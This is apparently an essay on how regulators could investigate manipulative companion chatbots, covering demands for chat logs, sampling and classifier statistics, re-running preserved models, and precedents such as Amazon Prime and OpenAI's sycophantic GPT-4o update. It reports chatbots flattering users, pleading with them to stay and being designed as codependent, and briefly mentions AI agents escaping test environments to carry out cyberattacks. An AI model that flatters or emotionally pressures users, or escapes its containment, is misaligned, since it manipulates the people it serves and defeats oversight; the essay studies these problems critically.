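In September 2025 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC mainly wanted to know how their chatbots affected children and teenagers, and described the inquiry as a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. Each company had 45 days to reply, and one of its officials had to swear to the answers. Many of the questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* would suit an investigation into manipulation.

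The FTC asked how each company planned to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, and which features had that effect or were likely to. It also requested monthly figures on how long people used the product, including the median and the 95th percentile. An average can hide the heaviest users, who matter most here. If the median user chats for ten minutes a day and the user at the 95th percentile chats for four hours, investigators know to study the heaviest users first.

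The companies had to list every source of income, including subscriptions, advertising and the sale of user data, and give monthly revenue by age group. They also had to disclose any link they had drawn between revenue and engagement. A chart showing that users who chat for an hour a day are more likely to renew would help explain why a company tolerated a chatbot that pleads with users to keep chatting.

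On character design, the FTC asked how companies choose, create and retire characters, and which design choices they made to compete with rivals. Companies had to rank their 100 most popular characters by number of users, by frequency of chats and by length of chats. The FTC also asked for the system prompts and other data that customize the 25 most popular characters in each age group.

The companies also had to describe their testing before and after release, with the version and date of each product they assessed. The FTC asked which protective measures they had considered or tested, and why they had rejected any. It defined research to include A/B tests, and requested all studies of how the product affected the length or frequency of chats. It also asked for complaints, with identifying details removed, and for documents about concerns that employees had raised.

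The FTC asked for less information about the conversations themselves. Companies had to explain how long they kept users' data, what summaries they generated from chats, and what happened after a user deleted something. They also had to supply a "representative sample" of the chatbot's output on certain subjects, such as the product's abilities, its risks and whether anyone had paid for a recommendation. The FTC did not request a random sample of all conversations, so a company could answer the order fully without disclosing how often its chatbot pleads with users to stay when they say goodnight.

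The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its studies can take years. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff did not report on the answers until September 2024. After a similar delay, a chatbot company might have replaced every model the study covered.

### The October 2026 demands

A separate FTC investigation is aimed at enforcement. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. By then, the companies had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

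*Scoop* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the FTC had sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson later confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi's unnamed source said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The source also expected the FTC to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make executives testify. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

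These demands focus on safety incidents, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the FTC asked about flattery, emotional pressure or obstacles to cancelling. The marketing materials could still support a deception charge if a company promised safeguards it did not have. The demands also show that the FTC is willing to use its enforcement tool on the largest chatbot companies.

### Powers in the EU

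#### National consumer authorities

Article 9 of the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation lets national authorities require any person or business to provide relevant information, data or documents, in any format and wherever they are stored. Authorities can also make test purchases, inspect premises, copy records and ask staff to explain those records. The wording does not exclude chat logs or system prompts.

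The regulation dates from 2017, and its drafters had web shops in mind. The European Commission's *Proposal for improved regulation*, a summary of the 2016 plan behind it, emphasizes using information from domain registrars and banks to identify a trader. Article 9 does not expressly let an authority make a company run an old model on new inputs. An authority could argue that the results are relevant data, but the company might reply that it only has to hand over what already exists.

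Getting records is also harder when the company is abroad. An authority in Riga can demand them from a California company that runs a companion app, but the company may ignore the demand if it has no office or assets in the EU.

#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission stronger powers over online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated as very large. It can demand information, inspect premises, order access to databases and algorithms, and require the company to explain them. By early 2026 the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it.

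The EU's Digital Services Act can already apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings about Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, after Grok generated sexualized images of real people. Earlier that month it had ordered X to keep internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. An agency investigating manipulation needs to send a similar order first, because a company may routinely delete old logs and prompts.

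#### The AI Act

Companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and national AI authorities, describing how they trained the model and what they designed it to optimize for. The AI Office can request this documentation and test the model. Authorities have wider access to documents and training data for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but an ordinary companion chatbot will seldom qualify.

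In October 2026 the Commission had draft rules on how the AI Office would run investigations. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total. That would help with models that take years to investigate. But consumer agencies do not have these powers and would have to ask the AI authorities for help. The documentation also describes the model, while a different company often owns the companion app's system prompt and memory.

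#### The proposed powers for the Commission

The Commission can currently coordinate consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules directly, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A coordinated case on a "widespread infringement with a Union dimension" requires a reasonable suspicion of violations in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. An online service operating across Europe will easily meet this test, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission investigations under the CPC Regulation*.

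The proposed new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, COM(2026) 1120, would let the Commission investigate large cases itself. Article 30(4) of the companion Digital Fairness Act would apply that power to widespread violations of that act. In the view of the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is the main reason the Commission wants to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly in every member state.

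According to EUbusiness, companies outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, and key steps in cross-border cases would have deadlines. For a companion app run from another continent, the representative might matter more than the new fines, because an authority would at least have someone in the EU who must deal with its demand for logs.

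Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organizations, had urged the Commission in its *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) to take such powers and to draw on its experience with the Digital Services Act. National authorities would keep the smaller cases. The Austrian Freedom Party (FPÖ) objects that national authorities would lose responsibilities, and its *Mit dem Digital Fairness Act macht sich Brüssel zur europäischen Verbraucherpolizei* (2026) accuses the Commission of making itself a European consumer police force.

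For chatbots, the case for a central investigator is fairly strong. Few of the 27 member states can afford specialists who analyze model versions and millions of conversations, and a company would rather answer one well-drafted demand than 27 different ones. However, national authorities would still handle many small companion apps, which could be among the worst offenders. Both the central investigator and national authorities would benefit if the final law clearly allowed them to order tests on preserved models.

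### Powers in Britain

The CMA can send a notice requiring a business to provide information or documents for a consumer investigation. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine a business up to 1% of worldwide turnover for failing to comply without a reasonable excuse, and to add daily penalties while the failure continues.

The digital competition section of the same 2024 act gives the CMA a more useful power to make a company carry out a demonstration or test, which could include running a chatbot with different instructions. Parliament did not expressly give the CMA that power for consumer cases.

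Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 CMA investigations in the 18 months since the agency gained its new enforcement powers. The CMA has settled seven of them. The six it opened after April 2026 concern companies such as Ryanair, Trainline and Microsoft, and none concerns a specialist companion chatbot provider.

### What to request

An agency should name the records that a chatbot produces or depends on. A demand for "all documents about manipulation" would yield little, because a company may never use that word.

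| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of chat logs | What the chatbot told real users, and how often | Why it did so, and what users had deleted |
| Every system prompt, with start and end dates | Whether the company told the chatbot to plead, flatter or sell | Behavior that came from training |
| Memory contents for the sampled accounts | What the software held about a user when it replied | Whether that information changed the reply |
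| Model versions and settings, with dates | Which version answered, and whether the conduct began with an update | What in the update caused it |
| Training objectives, including which replies earned rewards | Whether training favored longer chats or flattering answers | How much this affected one particular reply |
| A/B tests, with the underlying data | How a change affected time spent, renewals or cancellations | Effects that the company did not measure |
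| Internal evaluations | Which problems the company tested for, and what it found | Behavior of the full product, if staff tested only the model |
| Complaints and staff concerns | When the company learned of a problem | How common the problem was |

These records are much more useful together when they are dated, because investigators can then match changes in the chatbot's behavior to changes the company made. Suppose the logs show that in the first week of March, the share of farewells the chatbot met with a plea to stay rose from 1% to 8%. If the company added "encourage the user to keep chatting" to the system prompt on 3 March and changed nothing else, the new instruction is the likely cause. If it also released a new model that day, investigators cannot separate the effects of the two changes from the logs alone.

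An agency should request original records as well as summaries, since a claim such as "fewer than 1% of conversations raise concerns" depends on what the company's staff counted as a concern. The agency should also ask how the company stores conversations, because a log may omit web search results or a message that a safety filter replaced before the user saw it.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

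The best-known order to hand over chat logs comes from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. The publishers accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant.

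In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In December Wang refused to reconsider, reasoning that conversations without copied articles could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

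The same reasoning applies to manipulation. If OpenAI searched for phrases such as "please don't leave" and handed over only the matches, an agency would have examples of pleas but couldn't tell how common they were. It would also miss any plea that was worded differently. To calculate a rate, investigators need the harmless conversations too.

The judges relied on protections including the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs. Stein also noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls the government secretly records. But the ruling let private litigants see the logs in an existing lawsuit. A government agency that is still investigating may face objections under the Stored Communications Act and the Constitution, so it can cite the ruling to support a demand for logs, but the ruling doesn't authorize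 that demand.

An agency needs far fewer than 20 million conversations to estimate a rate. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 100,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94% to 1.06%, assuming reviewers label every conversation correctly. Larger samples are mainly useful for studying small groups, such as bereaved users in their first month.

### Deleted chats and intimate ones

OpenAI has said that it normally erases deleted and temporary ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. Other companies set their own deletion periods. An agency that takes three months to draft a demand may find that some of the evidence is gone. People probably delete embarrassing or upsetting conversations more often than routine ones, so the remaining logs would underrepresent them.

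The obvious solution, ordering the company to keep its chat logs, proved unpopular in the copyright case. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. OpenAI fought the order as a threat to privacy. For months, users who deleted a chat about a private matter, such as an abortion or an affair, could not rely on OpenAI to erase it. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

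A narrower order could require a company to save a random one in every thousand new conversations, including those that users later delete, and to erase them after six months unless the agency asks for an extension. A service with ten million conversations a day would save 10,000 of them. The company would still have to keep some chats it had promised to delete, so it should tell users about the order if the law allows.

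#### Removing names is not enough

Users may tell a companion chatbot about sexual fantasies, a spouse's violence or thoughts of suicide. Removing names and phone numbers from the logs helps protect them, but a user who mentions her job, her town and her son's rare illness remains easy to identify. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

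The privacy problem is worse when an agency wants to follow people over time. A random sample of conversations can show how often the chatbot pleads, but most of those conversations will be unconnected, and heavy users will be overrepresented. To learn whether the chatbot becomes clingier as a user grows attached, investigators must sample accounts and read many conversations from each, which makes those users easier to recognize.

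An agency can limit the intrusion by analyzing the logs on the company's premises or on a secure server without internet access. Software could first find the farewells, so that officials read only the last few messages of each conversation and request more if they need context. The agency should prevent staff from copying the text, record every time they open a conversation and publish only totals. It should also decide in advance what to do if staff find a user in immediate danger.

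If the logs stay with the company, the agency must make sure that nothing is missing. It can check them against its own undercover conversations. If testers held 800 conversations in June and the company's log contains only 760 of them, the agency should ask what happened to the other 40. It can also compare the wording of the logged conversations with its own recordings. The company should not know beforehand which accounts belong to testers.

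#### The rules for sales calls

Some businesses are already required to record telephone calls. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires sellers to record the entire call when a telemarketer already has a customer's account details and offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. Sellers must keep many of their telemarketing records for five years. EU investment firms must record phone calls about clients' orders and keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

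Both duties apply to conversations about a transaction. A chatbot rule could likewise require companies to keep exchanges about prices, renewals, refunds and cancellations. Those records would include the false claim that a contract does not allow cancellation and the companion chatbot's plea when a user tries to unsubscribe. They would not include the plea at bedtime, when nobody is buying or cancelling anything. Requiring companies to keep every intimate conversation for five years to catch that plea would probably do more harm than good.

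System prompts, training objectives and model versions generally don't contain users' private information. Companies could keep these for years with little risk to privacy, even if they kept only a small sample of conversations temporarily.

### Reading a million conversations with a classifier

Officials cannot read a million conversations, so they would use a classifier, a program that labels conversations, for example as manipulative or not. Suppose 1% of the conversations are manipulative, and the classifier flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

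| | Manipulative | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged conversations, or about 15%, are manipulative. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1. An agency that announced that 5.85% of conversations were manipulative would overstate the true rate nearly sixfold.

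If investigators know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations in these logs, it will flag 4.86% of all conversations. An investigator who still assumes a 5% false alarm rate will estimate the true rate at about −0.2%, which is impossible. Error rates measured in a laboratory test or on another company's chatbot are therefore a poor basis for a court case.

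Hand-checking a random sample from the same logs is safer. Suppose trained reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones without knowing which are which, and find manipulation in 154 of the flagged conversations and five of the unflagged ones.

- Flagged: 15.4% of 58,500 is about 9,010 conversations.
- Unflagged: 0.1% of 941,500 is about 940 conversations.

The estimated total is 9,950 conversations, or just under 1%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8,400 to 11,500, though the upper end should be somewhat higher because the second figure is based on only five cases. The classifier still saves work, since reading 6,000 conversations chosen entirely at random would give a wider interval of about 7,500 to 12,500.

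Checking the conversations that a screening program did not flag is tedious, since reviewers must read a thousand to find one case of manipulation. But a program trained on crude pleas might miss almost all subtle flattery, and an agency that read only the flagged conversations would then mistake those misses for good behavior by the company.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If they wrongly label one in a thousand harmless conversations there, they will add about 940 false cases to the estimate, so a second person should check their work, as in an undercover test. The company's expert should be able to examine the sample under the same privacy restrictions, because a court will give little weight to a rate the company could not test.

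Investigators can also use the flags as leads. They could compare the share of true cases before and after an update, or between users for whom the chatbot has a stored memory about loneliness and users for whom it doesn't. They should hand-check each group separately, because a classifier may raise more false alarms in one group than another. For example, lonely users might write more emotional messages and draw more flags even when the chatbot behaves the same way.

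### Running an old model again

If a company has preserved the model version that produced a reply, investigators can run it again on the same input. They need everything the software sent to the model, along with the same randomness settings and safety filters. If the log omits the search results, nobody can fully recreate the input, because the web has changed since.

A complete reconstruction may still produce different words, even with the randomness set to zero. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The wording varied because the computer's arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests it handles together. The company's engineers then rewrote part of the software and got 1,000 identical answers. Consumer products generally have not used software that prevents this variation,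 so a mismatch between the log and the reconstruction does not prove the log false.

Re-running a conversation is more useful for measuring probabilities and causes. Investigators could stop the bedtime conversation just before the chatbot's plea, then generate the next reply 200 times with the original system prompt and 200 times without the line that tells the chatbot to keep users talking. If it pleads 60 times with the line and ten times without it, the instruction clearly makes pleading more likely in that conversation. They could then restore the line and remove the memory that the user recently divorced, to test whether that memory also has an effect. To apply the result to the whole product, they would have to repeat the test on a random sample of conversations in which users say goodbye.

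This method works best for one reply at a time. If the re-run chatbot says "Sleep well" instead of pleading, the woman's next message in the log no longer makes sense, because she wrote it in answer to the plea. Investigators can have a program write her messages instead, but then they are studying a simulated user. They also cannot tell from a re-run whether the real woman would have gone to bed earlier if the chatbot had not pleaded with her to stay.

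Preserving a model is technically possible. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But many companion apps rent a model from another company, which may withdraw it when it chooses. An agency should send preservation orders to both companies at the start, because the app company holds the prompts and memories and the supplier may have the only copy of the model.

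The agency or a neutral expert should supervise the tests, which should run on an isolated copy of the product. A company can reasonably worry about its model weights leaking, and investigators can run a few hundred conversations without taking the weights away. They should record exactly which files they used and hash them, as they would a screen recording. Otherwise the company could quietly substitute an improved model, and the agency would have no way to tell.

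## Proving how the product was designed and what the company knew

Rerunning a preserved model can show that one line in the system prompt makes a chatbot plead more often, but not why somebody wrote that line or whether anyone at the company knew how it affected users. In the main US cases over websites and apps, the FTC answered similar questions with the companies' own memos, messages and experiments.

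### Amazon Prime

For years, many Amazon shoppers had to get past an offer of Prime, the company's paid membership, before they could check out. On one version of the page, an orange button read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Clicking it enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if she never finished her order. To decline, she had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery".

Customers could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks across four pages, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023). A button labeled "End Membership" led to three more pages of reminders, offers and warnings, all of which the customer had to click past before the membership ended. Amazon internally called this process Iliad.

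Anyone with an account could have recorded those pages, but outsiders could not see that Amazon had tried clearer designs and dropped them. The FTC alleged that in 2018 employees tested a sign-up page with a plainer button, a simple "No thanks" and a more visible price. Sign-ups fell, and the managers responsible for Prime ended the project. In 2019 a senior executive told staff to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced clearer pages in September 2020, lost subscriptions again, and decided that December to bring the old design back.

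A drop in sign-ups after a page is made plainer doesn't by itself prove that the old page tricked people, since the plainer page may also be less persuasive. Amazon's own surveys supplied much of the missing proof, because many people who cancelled said they had never meant to join.

The FTC sued Amazon under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew automatically. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the main terms before taking a customer's billing information. Images of Amazon's pages showed that the payment page came before the page with Prime's terms, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for the FTC on that point without a trial (*Order*, 17 September 2025).

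He left to a jury the harder questions of whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple. The FTC had a document stating that the goal of Iliad was to retain members who tried to cancel, while Amazon had experts and studies suggesting that customers understood the pages and could get through them.

Internal records mattered most in the case against the executives. The judge held that two of them would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had authority over Prime and had repeatedly received reports about customers' problems with it. They testified that they had not intended to break the law, but the FTC did not have to prove intent. The judge left the case against a third executive to the jury, partly because Prime did not report directly to him until 2021.

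Amazon settled on the fourth day of trial, so the jury never decided any of this (Goodwin, 2025, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*). It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for 35 million customers, by the FTC's estimate. Amazon maintained that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

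The FTC nearly missed much of its best evidence. It alleged that Amazon first proposed searching the files of eight of about 500 employees who might have had relevant material, and produced fewer than 9,000 documents in a year. The agency realized how much it had not received when Business Insider published leaked material in March 2022. It also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business discussions as privileged, a label that protects confidential legal advice. In June 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington granted the FTC's request for sanctions over those privilege claims in a separate *Order* (2025).

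Similarly, an agency investigating a chatbot would not know which employees tune the chatbot's personality, or that they discuss clinginess under a heading such as "warmth". Before it agrees to any list of people or search terms, it should ask for an organization chart and question an engineer under oath about who approves changes to the model's behavior.

### Epic Games and Credit Karma

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free video game that sells extras. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing and inconsistent buttons let players buy things by accident with a single press, and that children could run up charges without a parent's involvement.

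Epic's response to the problem turned a clumsy layout into a strong case. According to Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022), the FTC claimed that Epic ignored over a million complaints and repeated concerns from employees, and deliberately made its cancel and refund features harder to find. The National Law Review reports that the billing practices continued for more than three years. Epic settled and agreed to pay $245 million in refunds under an order the FTC finalized in 2023.

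Fortnite had more than 400 million registered users at the time, so a million complaints comes to about one for every 400 accounts. Even if Epic considered that share tiny, a company can learn what to fix from complaints that repeatedly describe the same charge from the same button.

Credit Karma, a personal finance company, told people that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, but lenders turned down about a third of those who applied. It made these claims from February 2018 to April 2021, according to Finextra's *FTC fines Credit Karma $3m over false pre-approved offers*. The FTC's complaint highlighted an A/B test by Credit Karma in which more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a claim that their odds were "excellent" (Venable, 2022).

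The test result proved only that the wording affected what people did, and the FTC used the rejections to show that the wording was false. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022), the agency also cited complaints to prove that Credit Karma knew people were misled, along with training materials that anticipated questions from "pre-approved" customers whose applications had failed. Credit Karma paid $3 million, and the FTC approved the final order in January 2023.

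This is the smallest of the three American cases, but it is the closest to a chatbot case because the company was testing wording. A chatbot company can run the same experiment by giving half its users a version that says "I'll miss you" when they leave. If that version keeps people talking longer and the company then gives it to everyone, an agency has proof that the company knew the words had that effect. As in the Credit Karma case, the agency would still need separate evidence that the words were deceptive or otherwise unlawful.

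### Two European decisions without internal memos

In all three American cases, the FTC could use the screen itself to show what customers saw, and it used internal records to argue that the company knew the design's effect and kept the design. European authorities have won large sums without such records.

In July 2025 the online fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay €40 million in France, mainly over fake discounts, after an investigation by the consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF. Investigators compared advertised discounts with Shein's earlier prices. In 57% of the cases they checked there was no reduction, and in 11% the price had gone up. Shein said it had corrected the problems within two months of hearing about them in 2024. The comparison was decisive because EU law defines the earlier price that a discount must refer to, so investigators did not have to establish what Shein's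 managers believed.

The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Part of the decision concerned the blue checkmark, which once meant that the company had verified an account. X began selling it to anyone, and the Commission found that this deceived users about who was behind an account. The evidence was the checkmark itself and X's published conditions for getting one. The rest of the decision concerned X's advertising database and researchers' access to data. X has challenged the decision in court.

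Both authorities could check a public claim against a fact. A chatbot that says "I'm a real person", or that a contract doesn't allow cancellation, makes the same sort of claim, and an agency could act on it without reading internal emails. Flattery and pleading can contain no false claim, so the agency must explain why the company's conduct was more than a friendly manner. Internal records can supply much of that explanation.

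### When an agency needs to prove knowledge

Liability under Section 5 and the EU's 2005 directive doesn't depend on what a company knew, but some penalties do. To obtain civil penalties from a company that broke a rule, or a law such as ROSCA, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited, or that a reasonable company would have known. In the Amazon case, the FTC pointed out that Amazon had described Prime to the agency in words that closely matched ROSCA's requirements, which suggested that Amazon knew the law.

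Executives are personally liable if they took part in the conduct or could control it, and if they knew about the misrepresentations, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and avoided finding out. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission fine a platform that was merely negligent.

No FTC rule deals specifically with chatbots that flatter or plead, so the agency usually could not get civil penalties for a first offense. It could if the chatbot obstructed a customer who was trying to cancel a subscription. ROSCA requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, and a chatbot that makes a customer confirm three times that she wants to leave would be hard to distinguish from Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process. Amazon argued that customers could also cancel through an online chat. The judge noted evidence that customers rarely used such alternatives, and said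 this could weigh against finding them simple.

### Where the design of a chatbot is recorded

No employee wrote the companion chatbot's bedtime plea, but employees made the choices that made it likely, and most of those choices leave records.

A chatbot's system prompt is the closest equivalent to the design drawings for a web page. In July 2025, users published what appeared to be the system prompt for Ani, a companion character in xAI's Grok app. It described her as extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship with the user. If the text is genuine, an agency could use it to show that Ani's possessive replies were designed and not a fluke of the model. The agency would have to get the original from xAI, because users can only extract such text by prompting the chatbot to reveal it, and the chatbot may garble or invent parts of it.

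Companies also write guidelines on what a character may say, which staff and contractors use to write or judge training examples. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Such a document proves that a company considered a type of reply and permitted it, but it doesn't show how often the company's chatbots gave that type of reply.

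Training leaves a different kind of record. Companies collect example conversations for the model to imitate and pay people to choose the better of two replies. If the instructions tell these raters to prefer the reply that "keeps the user engaged", a model trained on thousands of their choices may learn to plead, even though the instructions never mention pleading. The instructions would then be important evidence, as would the examples that raters scored highly.

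Performance targets help explain why a company keeps a design that its own staff dislike. According to the FTC, Amazon judged its Prime department largely by the number of subscribers, so making a page clearer lowered that number and made the department look worse. A team that must raise a chatbot's daily users has a similar reason to tolerate a clingy chatbot.

The last choice is which version to release, and an agency might find evidence there comparable to Amazon's abandoned pages. Suppose a memo compares two candidates. The first pleads with users to stay in 8% of farewells, and users spend an average of 21 minutes a day with it. The second pleads in 1%, and users spend 19 minutes. If executives read those figures and release the first, they have chosen the pleading, even though none of them wrote it.

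### The GPT-4o update

The best public record of such a choice comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

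#### What changed in training

To train a model for ChatGPT, OpenAI has it learn from a broad set of ideal responses, then gives it prompts and scores its answers with several reward signals. These measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behavior.

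The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so rewarding the model for their approval probably made it more agreeable.

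#### What the tests showed

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each model before release, felt that its behavior was "slightly off", though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not require models to pass a test for it before launch.

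The company had to choose between its measurements and its testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call", and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered it the biggest mistake of the episode.

That November, four employees told The New York Times that users in the A/B tests were also more likely to come back each day to the version that OpenAI chose. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it looks at users' ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" in such tests. If the employees were right, the company had evidence before launch that the more flattering model made users more likely to return.

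#### The withdrawal and after

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over behavior problems even when the A/B tests looked good.

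GPT-4o stayed in use in its earlier form. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users protested at losing the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, families of users who had died had sued the company over GPT-4o's behavior, and states have since filed their own suits.

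### What an agency could prove from OpenAI's account

OpenAI's account would prove much about the design. The company admits that the model was sycophantic, names the training change that probably contributed, and gives the dates. It also admits that it knew of the general risk, heard its testers' doubts, and released the model anyway. An agency can use a company's own statements against it in an American court.

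US federal courts do not let a party use a later repair to prove that the other side was at fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. OpenAI could therefore object if an agency presented the rollback as proof of fault. Several appeals courts have declined to extend that protection to a company's analysis of what went wrong, so an agency could probably use the blog post more easily than the rollback it describes.

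The account does not prove that OpenAI knew before the launch that this model was sycophantic. The phrase "slightly off" is much weaker evidence of knowledge than the Amazon memo, which said that customers signed up without knowing it. The good test results also help OpenAI, unless the agency can show that the company took users' approval as a sign of quality when it had reason to suspect that the model was flattering them. To show that, investigators would need the testers' original notes, the A/B data on how often people returned, and the messages in which managers discussed both.

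It also doesn't show that anyone paid for a subscription, or kept one, because of the flattery. Another weakness of a case over the April update is that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An agency would have more to ask about OpenAI's later decision to offer GPT-4o to paying customers after measuring it as much more sycophantic than its replacement. OpenAI could answer that those customers knew both models and chose the one they preferred.

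The account is most useful for judging what companies did afterward. Since May 2025, no large chatbot company can plausibly claim it didn't know that rewarding users' approval might produce flattery. The FTC made a similar point about Epic, saying the company had continued its practices despite earlier cases against other companies over children's in-app purchases.

### A tendency that nobody wrote down

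Somebody has to build a web page that hides a refund button, but a model can learn to plead with users because people rated warm replies slightly higher. Its developers may notice only when users complain. An agency might therefore search every prompt, guideline and message at the company and find nothing about pleading.

Even careful records may not reveal the cause. OpenAI had tested its changes individually and found each one beneficial, so an investigator who read those tests would not have found the cause. Retraining the model without one of the rewards could help identify it, but would be expensive for a large model. An agency should first ask whether the company has already made such comparisons and whether it saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Testing those copies with the same scripted farewells would show when the pleading began.

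An agency can usually prove a breach from the chatbot's replies even when a document is missing, but without it, the agency will find it harder to win civil penalties or hold executives personally liable.

Companies might also respond by measuring less. If an A/B test can become evidence, a lawyer may advise against running one that counts pleas, and the Amazon case shows that some managers already dislike written records. According to the FTC, a vice president scolded an employee who had raised concerns about the sign-up process in a long email chain for discussing it by email. An agency can partly counter this by treating a failure to test for a well-known risk as evidence of recklessness. It should also give companies credit for testing and then fixing what they find, so that they aren't worse off for looking for problems.

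### Warnings that a company ignored

When no document explains how a chatbot's tendency arose, an agency can still prove that the company learned of it and left it in place. This is weaker evidence than an experiment like Credit Karma's, where the company deliberately chose the winning version, since a company may ignore a problem because it has a backlog or doubts the problem is real. But it is easier to obtain, and it suits chatbots because the agency doesn't have to show that anyone designed the behavior.

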